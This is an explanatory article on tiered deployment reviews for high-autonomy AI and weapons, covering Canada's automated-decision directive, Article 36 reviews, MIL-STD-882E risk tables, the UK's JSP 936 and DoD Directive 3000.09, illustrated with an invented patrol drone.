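# Deployment Reviews for High-Autonomy AI: Approval Tiers, Blocking Deficiencies and Auditable Decisions

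## What a tiered deployment review is

A deployment review is a staged examination of whether an organisation may develop a system further or put it to use, carried out by people answerable for the result. A tiered review sets stricter requirements for more dangerous systems. A program that answers questions about a library's opening hours may need only a manager's consent, while a weapon that picks its own targets needs test results, legal advice and a senior official's signature. Armed forces, road regulators, government departments and AI companies all run such reviews under different names. "Stewardship review" is a descriptive label for all of them, not the title of an official standard. Official counterparts include the legal review of new weapons in international law, the Pentagon's senior review of certain autonomous weapons, Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, and the capability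 thresholds at which AI companies such as OpenAI promise stronger safeguards.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty prescribes no review procedure, though some states had their own before it existed. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), a handbook from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites formal reviews in Sweden and the United States from as early as 1974.

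### Coverage and tier

A review starts by testing whether it applies to the system. The Canadian federal government publishes its rules for automated decisions in enough detail to trace each step. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in force before June 2025 covered any system, tool or statistical model that officials used to make an administrative decision about a client, such as a ruling on a benefit claim, or a related assessment. It covered only systems in production, so a prototype in a test environment needed no review. Amendments of 24 June 2025 strengthened senior-level accountability and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

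Weapons reviews have a wider scope. The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, which reprints much of the handbook, includes off-the-shelf purchases, modified weapons, weapons that are new only to the buyer, and the methods of using them. Officials who are unsure whether a device is a weapon should ask the review authority, so that the office that wants the device doesn't decide.

Once a system falls under the review, someone must set its tier, which determines how much evidence the reviewers need and who decides. The plainest reason to set a high tier is the severity of the harm the system could cause. At the same error rate, a spam filter might misfile a newsletter, while software that sorts emergency calls could cause a death. Likelihood also matters. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a German regulator's guide to the European Union's AI Act, defines risk as the probability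 of harm combined with its severity. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, illustrates the trade-off with an example in which an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might both be too high.

Greater autonomy raises a system's tier because people have less chance to catch its mistakes. If an assistant only drafts an email, the user can notice a wrong recipient before sending it, but that chance is lost if the assistant sends the email itself. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates the autonomy of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, on a five-level scale. The scale runs from agents whose user directs every action to agents whose user can only watch.

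A person's formal role in the process is weak evidence of oversight, though. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems in which the human only ticks a box and has no real room for judgment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates deployments from T0 to T4, and a deployment reaches T2 only when the approval log shows that people's approvals are substantive, whatever the settings require. The scale is not a direct measure of danger, according to the paper, since a T4 system that reliably falls back to a safe state may be safer than a T3 system whose human backup is unreliable.

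Reversibility matters because an action whose harm can't be repaired has to be checked beforehand. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an engineering system that its deployers limited to giving advice, although it was technically capable of acting. They did this partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well, and partly because they had no independent way to verify the system's outputs. The paper allows for more autonomy later, one workflow at a time, where the task is bounded and reversible and automatic checks have matured.

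The tier a project receives can depend on the method used to assess these properties. Canada uses a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on mitigation, worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool reduces its risk score by 15%. It then converts the score to a percentage of the maximum and assigns the project to one of four levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75%. A project with 130 risk points would score 77%, which is Level IV, the highest. With the 15% reduction, it would score 110.5 points, or 65%, which is Level III.

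Adding up points can understate a severe impact. The questions on impact, which include reversibility and duration, carry 52 of the 169 points, and the type of decision carries another 8. A project with the top score on both and zero everywhere else would reach 36%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the answer, which can make a project look less risky than it is. Caputo and colleagues recommend roughly the reverse. They would use a safety buffer, sized to the likely measurement error, to keep borderline systems out of the lower tier, and would make the buffer larger as the tiers become more dangerous.

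### Evidence, decision and renewed review

A system's tier determines how much evidence its review requires. Under the pre-2025 Canadian text, a Level I system needed no peer review, Levels II and III needed at least one outside expert or a peer-reviewed publication of the system's specifications, and Level IV needed at least two experts or such a publication. At Levels III and IV, a human also had to make the final decision in each case. Some reviews spread the evidence over several checkpoints. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) requires reviewers to confirm a project's risk tier and examine its threat model (an account of who or what might make it fail) before the project leaves the specification phase. Before deployment, the project must pass staging tests, with monitoring running and a procedure for rolling the system back. The evidence may also take the form of a safety case, a structured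 argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

The source of the evidence matters as much as the amount. The ICRC holds that a state buying a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot rely solely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another state. It says reviewers should have the power to demand information and order tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles* likewise treats a vendor's certificate as insufficient on its own, because the classification must also cover the buyer's configuration.

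A blocking deficiency is a fault or a gap in the evidence that, under the rules, prevents approval until someone fixes or formally waives it. Missing evidence alone can block approval. For example, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives the status "U" to a financial agent with no reliability profile. The institution must then fill the gap, suspend the agent's work or document that it accepts a high risk.

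Who may approve a deployment is a separate question from whether the system passes its tests. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, distinguishes whether the technology can support a deployment, whether law, contract and policy permit it, and whether someone accountable has decided to accept the remaining risk. None of these implies the others, and an organisation may authorise less than the technology could support. In Canada's pre-2025 text, the decision to accept the remaining risk required more senior approval at higher tiers. Levels I and II needed no special approval, Level III needed the deputy head, the department's top official, and Level IV needed the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The mitigation discount in the example above would therefore have moved the decision from the Treasury Board to the deputy head.

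In their memo, Caputo and colleagues raise a harder objection about AI companies, which mostly run their own reviews. The companies have the technical expertise, but competition pushes them to cut corners, especially on the strongest systems. They see the level of risk society should accept as a question for governments and public deliberation.

An approval covers only the system, use and circumstances that the reviewers examined, and a change in any of these can reopen it. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an older system counts as new if its scope or functions change in a way that could affect decisions. For weapons, the ICRC says that new evidence about performance or effects, even after purchase, or a new treaty that binds the state can also reopen an approval. Caputo and colleagues point out that a newly capable criminal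 group or a new technique for getting round a model's safeguards can push an unchanged model into a higher tier. The passage of time can also prompt a new review. The AutoPractices Project's toolkit *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) advises planners to consider, before development, how long a military AI system may run before someone must review or retest it.

### Four outcomes and three ways past a stop

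A review can end in approval, conditional approval, return for more evidence, or refusal. Approval produces an authorisation, the recorded decision that people may use a named system for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Conditional approval allows people to use the system while a deficiency remains unresolved, but limits the time, place, users or functions. A return keeps the system out of use until its developers supply the missing evidence. Refusal is final unless the proposal changes.

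The ICRC notes that a force could hardly use a weapon with a very wide blast lawfully against a military target among a concentration of civilians, though other uses might be lawful. Reviewers could approve such a weapon with restrictions, or ask for modifications before approving it. Any restrictions must go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures so that the soldiers using the weapon know about them. If reviewers find that the law prohibits the weapon, its development or acquisition should stop. *AI-GRACE* applies similar logic to software. The decision sets operating limits, a duration and grounds for revocation, and if no acceptable set of limits remains, the organisation does not deploy.

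An organisation can also proceed after a stop without fixing the deficiency. One route is an exemption, which places a whole class of systems outside the review. The directive does not cover the Canadian Armed Forces, because they do not meet the statutory definition of a department, but it does cover the Department of National Defence. Exemption is the hardest of these routes to audit because no one has to open a file.

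A waiver sets aside a requirement for a system that falls under the review. US federal agencies can use one for "high-impact" AI, whose outputs serve as a basis for consequential decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. Such AI normally needs testing before deployment and a documented impact assessment. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that the White House budget office kept an earlier waiver process when it revised these rules, but now requires agencies to publicly disclose the waivers they grant. Agencies must also publish a justification, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

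An override is a decision by leadership to proceed with a system that the reviewers found against. Whether it is legitimate depends on what the reviewers were judging. If they weighed risk, a more senior person may weigh it differently and sign a risk acceptance. If they judged legality, seniority is not a valid reason to overrule them. The ICRC finds it difficult to justify acquiring a weapon without a favourable legal determination. It does allow for appeals, which two states expressly provided for when the handbook was published, but the appeal body must know the law of war and decide on legal grounds.

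### What makes a decision auditable

Reviewers have to fix their criteria before the results come in, so that an auditor has something to check the decision against. Otherwise a team that has seen a failing score can change the pass mark. By Caputo and colleagues' definition, a tier specifies the response in advance, and the AutoPractices Project sets risk thresholds at the first stage of a military system's life. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) also proposes versioning the decision rules so that no one can change them later without being noticed.

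The evidence then has to remain available after the decision. Canada's pre-2025 text required departments to keep every released version of the proprietary software in an automated system, and reserved the government's right to test it and to bring in outside auditors. The ICRC recommends archiving all opinions and decisions, which helps most when a modified version of an old weapon comes back for review. It also suggests that a committee that cannot agree might vote, write majority and minority reports, or leave the decision to the chair. The minority report is most useful to a later reader because it records the objection and the reasons for it.

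The deciders also need to give reasons, and a particular person has to sign. Canada's questionnaire records the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program, and its results page explains why the system received its level. With an expiry date, permission lapses unless somebody renews it, instead of continuing until somebody objects. The decision record documents what was authorised, by whom, on what evidence, with what dissent and until when.

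An audit of a system's behaviour examines its logs, errors and accidents. An audit of the decision to authorise the system examines what the organisation knew when it gave approval and whether it followed its own rules. Neither audit can replace the other, because a system can run for years without an accident after a careless approval, or fail in a way that no test would have found despite a careful one.

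Each audit has a weak point. Manheim and Homewood observe that checking logs works only if the procedure can establish what happened, and even human reviewers miss errors. Checking a decision depends on access to the record. Canadian departments must publish the final results of their impact assessments, while parties to Additional Protocol I must share their weapons review procedures with each other but need not share their findings.

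## Sign-off by rank in US and British defence safety rules

The US Department of Defense and the British Ministry of Defence both use a system's risk rating to decide who must approve it. The American method is in MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard for all military equipment, including its software, and the British method is in JSP 936, a directive that covers only AI. The American method is more mechanical because its tables assign a risk level to each hazard. If a program skips the safety work its software needs, the tables also assign a risk level to that omission, and an official must accept the risk.

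The tables come from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of MIL-STD-882E. The current edition adds Change 1 of 27 September 2023, which GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists as active. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a summary for procurement staff, includes a duty, absent from the 2012 general requirements, to assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapon systems. Hales's *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (2023) connects Change 1 with the department's plan to reduce civilian harm.

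MIL-STD-882F may replace the current standard, MIL-STD-882E. A conference presentation from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2024) reported 62 gaps in 882E and a plan for the Air Force to prepare 882F if a joint working group recommended it. In May 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) still applied 882E with Change 1 in its safety rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test organisation. Those rules refer to the same four risk levels and five software categories as the 2012 text. DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, also cites the standard.

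### From hazard to signature

Engineers begin by listing hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that causes unintentional death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Intended harm, such as a missile killing the enemy soldiers its crew aimed at, is not a mishap.

Each hazard receives a severity category and a probability level. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, significant, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical hazards could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal hazards could make someone miss a day of work or cost the department at least $100,000, and Negligible hazards are those with less severe effects. The scale has no separate category for mass casualties, so a hazard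 that could kill one person has the same severity as one that could kill a hundred.

Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable. The standard combines it with severity as follows:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
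| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard there, so a hazard that could kill someone stays at Medium or above until designers remove it.

An appendix to the standard gives example figures for the probability levels. Improbable means a chance below one in a million, Remote runs from there to one in 1,000, Occasional to one in 100 and Probable to one in 10. These figures mean little without a period of exposure. Suppose an armed drone patrols the perimeter of a military base, and its developers estimate that it will wrongly kill someone once in two million patrols. Measured per patrol, that probability is Improbable and the risk is Medium. But if the drone flies five patrols a day for ten years, it will make 18,250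 patrols, and the chance of a wrongful killing over its life will be about 0.9%, which makes the probability Occasional and the risk High.

The standard allows either denominator but requires the program to document its numerical definitions of probability, so a reviewer can see which one the program chose. The Arnold complex goes further and requires every hazard analysis to include the exposure period.

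Before the military exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, an official of the right rank must accept the risk. The standard leaves the choice of ranks to separate department instructions. A 2012 NDIA briefing lists the ranks in force at the time. The component acquisition executive, who heads procurement for a military service, accepted High risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, accepted Serious risks, and the manager of the individual program accepted Medium and Low risks. In the US Navy, an assistant secretary accepted High risks, according to *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007).

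The department has since reorganised the instruction that set these ranks, including replacing its part on systems engineering with *Engineering of Defense Systems* (Department of Defense, 2020). The Department of the Air Force (2023) still referred to the top two ranks when it ordered one of its centres to keep a database of safety risks that acquisition executives and program executive officers had accepted.

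For Serious and High risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree. The representative must be equivalent in rank to the official who accepts the risk, so the troops who will work beside the machine can't be represented only by a junior officer.

Local rules can change which rank accepts each level of risk. At the Arnold complex, the commander accepts High risks without consulting anyone outside, and two higher safety offices are notified within five working days. The head of a group or division accepts what the standard calls Serious risks, and a squadron head accepts the rest. An auditor who reads "High" on a form therefore needs to know whose rules applied to work out who had to accept the risk.

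### Software control and the criticality index

Probability is hard to estimate for software. A manufacturer can count how often a valve has failed, but most software is written for one application and has no comparable history. The Department of Defense therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware. There are five categories:

- **Autonomous** software controls the hardware in a way that leaves no possibility of a planned, safe intervention before a mishap.
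- **Semi-autonomous** software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to detect the fault and intervene. The category also includes displays that require an operator to take a set action immediately.
- **Redundant fault tolerant** software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups for each hazardous condition.
- **Influential** software supplies safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
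- **No safety impact** software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information.

In the safety standard, "autonomous" means something different than in US weapons policy, where it describes a weapon that selects and engages targets without further operator intervention. Under the standard, such a weapon could count as semi-autonomous if an independent device had time to block the shot. An engine controller with no AI could count as autonomous if nothing could correct it in time.

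The control category and the severity of the possible mishap together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most demanding:

| Software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

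The index sets the minimum work a program must do. At index 1, the program must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and index 5 requires nothing once safety engineers have judged that the software does not affect safety. An index of 1 means that the software needs a lot of work before anyone should trust it, not that it is bad.

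If the program leaves any of this work unspecified or incomplete, the standard requires it to record the software's contribution to the system's risk as High at index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4. The program manager must then document the decision either to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the risk.

The rule also covers unspecified work, so a program cannot avoid it by leaving the analysis out of the contract. However, a program that has finished everything except its code analysis gets the same High rating as one that has done nothing.

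An advisory appendix recommends more generally that programs assess insufficient evidence as risk. Safety engineers have a similar convention for fault trees, diagrams that show how component failures combine to cause an accident. A 2018 NDIA presentation cites a military handbook that treats a software error as certain, with a probability of one, unless analysis supports a lower figure.

Finishing the work does not guarantee a low rating, because the work may expose a defect. In the appendix's example criteria, the rating for a software defect depends largely on how many independent interlocks (devices that block a dangerous action) or human actions remain between the defect and a catastrophic or critical outcome. The risk is High if none remain, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three.

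The easiest way to avoid these requirements is to classify the software as having no safety impact, for which the Arnold complex asks only for a statement. An auditor with limited time should probably check that classification first, because a mistake there removes every later requirement.

### The patrol drone

The invented patrol drone shows how the tables work together. Its engagement software decides whether a person near the fence is an intruder and, if so, fires without an operator. One hazard is that the software mistakes a soldier returning to base for an intruder.

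The soldier could die, so the severity is Catastrophic. Nothing can stop the shot once the software has decided to fire, so the software falls into the autonomous category. The table gives index 1 for this combination, so the program must do the full set of analyses and tests.

Suppose the program completes everything except the code analysis, because a supplier refuses to hand over its source code. The program must then record the software's contribution to risk as High. Under the ranks in the 2012 briefing, the program manager could not accept this risk alone. The manager could buy the analysis, perhaps by paying the supplier for access, or prepare a risk assessment for the component acquisition executive. A user representative of equivalent rank would have to agree before the executive could accept the risk.

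The developers' estimate of one wrongful killing in two million patrols would not change this. Under the ordinary matrix, that estimate could have produced a Medium risk, which the program manager could accept, but the software rule sets the software's contribution to risk at High until the required work is complete.

Changes to the design would alter the result, though not always as one might expect:

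| Version of the drone | Control category | Severity | Index | Risk if the work is incomplete | Who accepts it (2012 ranks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires with no chance of intervention | Autonomous | Catastrophic | 1 | High | Acquisition executive |
| Fires unless an independent safety device blocks it in time | Semi-autonomous | Catastrophic | 1 | High | Acquisition executive |
| Fires only if an operator completes the command, with independent backups | Redundant fault tolerant | Catastrophic | 2 | Serious | Program executive officer |
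| Fires a dye marker that could at worst cost someone a day's work | Autonomous | Marginal | 3 | Medium | Program manager |

An independent safety device might make the drone much safer, but it does not reduce the required work or the rank of the signatory. The version that needs an operator moves down one level, but the operator doesn't necessarily make it safe. The Arnold complex's rules put the rate of human error in safety-critical tasks at between one in 1,000 and one in 10. Under those rules, engineers can't rate a mishap's probability below the third-highest level when a human action is the main safeguard. In the standard's matrix, a potentially fatal hazard at that level is still rated High.

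The index is also weak for this drone if its target recognition is a trained model. Much of such a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so the code may reveal little about which people the drone will shoot. The standard defines software to include data, but its required tasks include an analysis of code and no comparable analysis of training data. Program staff could complete every task at index 1 and still know too little about how the drone behaves at dusk or in the rain, unless their safety tests covered those conditions.

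### JSP 936 and the British approval levels

The British directive deals with trained models more directly. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), Part 1 of the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, notes that engineers often can't trace a requirement for the whole system down to the detailed behaviour of a machine-learning component. It requires them to show that the training algorithm and the data together meet the intent of the requirement. Engineers must also keep separate training, test and verification data, and test the system at the edges of its intended operating conditions.

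On the page introducing a 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence described Part 1 as its principal policy framework for AI. Version 1.1, dated November 2024, was in force at the time. The ministry must review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

JSP 936 requires an ethical risk rating for every AI use case within its scope. The assessment covers physical harm, discrimination, reliability and whether humans remain responsible for the outcome, so a language model used in human resources is rated on the same scale as a weapon. Search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of office software are outside the scope.

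The rating combines impact and likelihood and determines who approves the project. The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or by exception ministers, approve projects with Critical or Severe risks. Major risks go to department-level oversight, such as by the committees on military requirements and investment. Moderate and Minor risks stay with the ministry's Top Level Budget organisations, the large bodies through which it manages its spending, and these can delegate the decision further.

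Each of these organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025), every major organisation in the ministry has done so. The officer must make sure that AI projects have adequate assurance and that someone identifies and manages any trade-off between ethics and military effectiveness. When a system passes to another organisation, for example from development to operational use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. High-risk projects still need approval from the more senior levels. Each organisation's executive board sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, which must be backed by auditable evidence.

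The British and American rules differ most in how they treat untested safeguards. The British level of approval depends on the risk that would remain if the controls were in place and "working as intended", so a team that is too optimistic about its controls could take a dangerous system to too low a level for approval. The 2012 American briefing instead has officials accept the risk of the system as it stands on the day of fielding, whether or not all the planned safeguards are ready and verified.

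JSP 936 also has no automatic penalty for missing evidence. The people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate. If a supplier's evidence falls short, the ministry's team may have to produce more of its own. Relying on judgement allows finer distinctions than the American rule, under which one missing analysis counts the same as all of them, but it also makes it easier for a team to persuade itself that its evidence is adequate.

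An outsider can't work out what rating the patrol drone would receive in Britain. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe a toolkit that matches risks to the approval levels in JSP 936 to show who needs to own each risk. A military ethics website's page on *JSP 936* says the toolkit is Part 2 of the directive and isn't currently available to the public. The public text shows who approves a Critical risk, but not how bad or how likely a wrongful killing must be to be rated Critical.

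JSP 936 singles out for special attention any application that involves the use of force or is novel or contentious. If someone at the top of the department had to own the drone's risk, its team would have to refer it to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets the ministry's AI policy.

The team would also have to show meaningful human control, which is difficult for a weapon that fires without an operator. JSP 936 contains no list of banned systems, and the ministry expects that developers can modify most concepts until they comply. For the drone, that might mean limiting where and when it can fire, or requiring a person to approve each shot.

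### Whether a signature can replace a repair

Rules like these can be criticised for letting a senior official sign for a fault instead of having it fixed, and the American text largely supports that criticism. It defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, and no cell of its matrix forbids use. When software work is missing, it explicitly lets the program manager choose between having the work done and preparing the paperwork to accept the risk. An acquisition executive could approve the patrol drone for service with no code analysis without breaking the standard, provided the user representative agreed.

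The standard does put mitigation before acceptance. Designers should first try to remove the hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, and then add warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programs should avoid relying on them alone where someone could die. But a program has to reduce risk only as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, and a late program can nearly always argue that its schedule leaves no time for a repair.

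A program can also change the tables if its service formally approves. The changed tables must derive from the originals, and the advisory appendix recommends that a tailored software table require at least as much work as the standard one. The Arnold complex uses its own matrix, in which the standard's Serious system risk becomes Medium.

Signing to accept a risk is less lasting than repairing the fault. According to the 2012 briefing, an acceptance is valid only for one configuration of the system and one set of operating conditions. If accident reports or user feedback later show that the risk is higher, someone must accept it again. The Arnold complex reviews High risks every year and Low risks every three years, and it requires a new acceptance whenever the system changes. For a drone whose software changes every few months, a senior official would have to keep accepting the risk from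 an unrepaired fault, and at some point repairing it might be less trouble.

The user representative must also agree, but this check protects only some of the people at risk. The representative speaks for the forces that will use the drone or, in a test, for the command responsible for whoever is exposed. Nobody in the process represents a shepherd who walks past the fence. Change 1 may have narrowed this gap, since it is linked to the policy on civilian harm, but a duty to assess harm to civilians would still not give them a say in whether to accept it.

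The Air Force's database of accepted High and Serious risks would be a good place to look for how often officials sign off on a risk instead of fixing it. The database is on a SharePoint site for Air Force safety offices and others who need it, so outsiders probably can't use it.

Unlike the American standard, the British directive, JSP 936, requires the ministry to halt development or deployment safely if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or a catastrophic risk is present. The halt lasts until the ministry can manage the risk sufficiently. The directive also bars the ministry from adopting AI for uses that are too hard to assure. On the text alone, the ministry should therefore have to take the patrol drone out of service if it starts shooting the wrong people, even if an official has signed off on its use.

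The stop in JSP 936 is less firm than it looks. The directive does not name the official who must order it, and the public text gives no threshold for "sufficiently" managed. Its cover note describes the directive as in many ways an ideal end state, and tells teams that can't yet meet it to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. If a system cannot meet a requirement, the team can tailor the requirement, provided that it assesses and manages the additional risk. A British program could therefore also go ahead without a code analysis. It would have to record its reasons but, unlike an American program, would not automatically have to record the gap as a High risk.

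## The Pentagon's two senior reviews for autonomous weapons

An American weapon that chooses its own targets may need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops use it in operations. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of DoD Directive 3000.09, sets this rule. It adds to the safety standard MIL-STD-882E, under which the rank of the official who must sign off depends on how severe and how likely an accident is. Under the directive, the need for senior approval depends on whether the weapon selects its own targets, what it attacks and whether an operator can stop it.

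Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the department wanted to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target.

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the current version of the directive on 25 January 2023. The department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and an official quoted on the DoD ManTech website called the new text "a clarification, not a major change". It grew from 15 pages to 24, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense, and added a flowchart and a permanent working group to guide programs through the reviews.

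### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without needing an operator to start its attacks, even if an operator can watch it and call them off. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Both kinds must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which is looser than the control by hand that news reports often describe. A US government white paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. For example, a commander who sends a weapon over open sea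 for an hour, knowing that only enemy warships are there, might exercise enough judgment before launch. The same weapon in a harbour full of ferries might need someone to confirm each target.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023. It does not apply to some systems, including cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

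### The approvers and their checks

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, all three reviewers must approve it again, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees the purchase and upkeep of equipment, replacing the research under secretary. The directive has no rule for settling a disagreement, so one refusal should stop a weapon unless someone obtains a waiver.

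In the largest programs, formal development starts at Milestone B, a decision point in the purchasing process. In others, it starts after the preliminary design review. Laboratory work and field experiments before that point need no senior approval. Fielding means any operational use, however the department buys the weapon, so even a prototype needs the second review before a service can use it in war.

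The working group supports the approvers. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the chief digital and AI officer and the director of operational testing, and from several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be government employees or serving members of the military. Representatives of the General Counsel and the testing director can raise objections in the group, but neither official is an approver.

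The approvers must verify seven matters at each stage, which do not match exactly:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow this judgment and lawful use |
| Limits on attacks | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, or else stops or consults the operator | No separate check |
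| Risk to non-targets | The design and the concept for using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have shown that the system can be reprogrammed quickly |
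| Training and doctrine | No separate check | Adequate training and doctrine exist, and operators and commanders use them |
| Operator controls | No separate check | Trained operators can understand the system, see its status, and switch functions on and off |
| AI ethics | Plans exist for following the department's AI principles | The use of AI will be consistent with those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

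A team can pass the first review with designs and plans, since there may be no finished weapon to test. The second mostly requires working safeguards and demonstrated performance. For example, the invented drone from the previous section patrols a base and shoots intruders without an operator. Before development, its team might satisfy the check on human judgment with a design that lets a commander confine the drone to one stretch of fence at certain hours. Before fielding, the team would have to demonstrate that soldiers with the planned training can set those limits and understand what the drone will do within them.

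The second list has no separate check on danger to bystanders. The approvers must consider whether the testing was adequate given the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and the directive's general policy requires confidence that weapons stay within their intended time and area. But a program could complete its file for the second review without a specific finding on how often the drone might shoot the wrong person.

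The check on AI ethics is still a prediction at the second stage, and some evidence suggests that programs struggle with it. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review based on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were early, and it isn't clear that any was under senior review. Still, a weapon with no monitoring plan should fail the second review.

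The approvers verify that lawyers have completed a review, but not that the lawyers found the weapon lawful. A separate provision addresses lawfulness by requiring the services to support only weapons that are consistent with applicable law.

None of the checks has a numerical pass mark. The directive requires tests of a weapon's reliability but does not state how reliable it must be. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, and leaves the approvers to judge what is acceptable. One number could hardly suit every weapon, since a failure that is harmless in a radio jammer could be fatal in a missile. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so particular programs may have their own figures. Without those figures, an auditor could confirm that the tests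 took place but not that the weapon passed them.

### The four exemptions

Four categories of weapon need no senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- **Supervised defences for people**, which intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases or vehicles with people in them. They may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
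- **Supervised defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels** on operations, also only against materiel targets.
- **Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons** used against materiel targets, such as a device that jams a drone's radio.

The directive exempts all semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode from the senior review, although the Congressional Research Service primer describes the review as covering some semi-autonomous weapons. Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary tests, legal reviews and purchasing decisions.

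The 2023 revision added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption could be broad because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies, comes near an enemy tank formation and opens fire on the tanks, which are materiel but usually have people inside.

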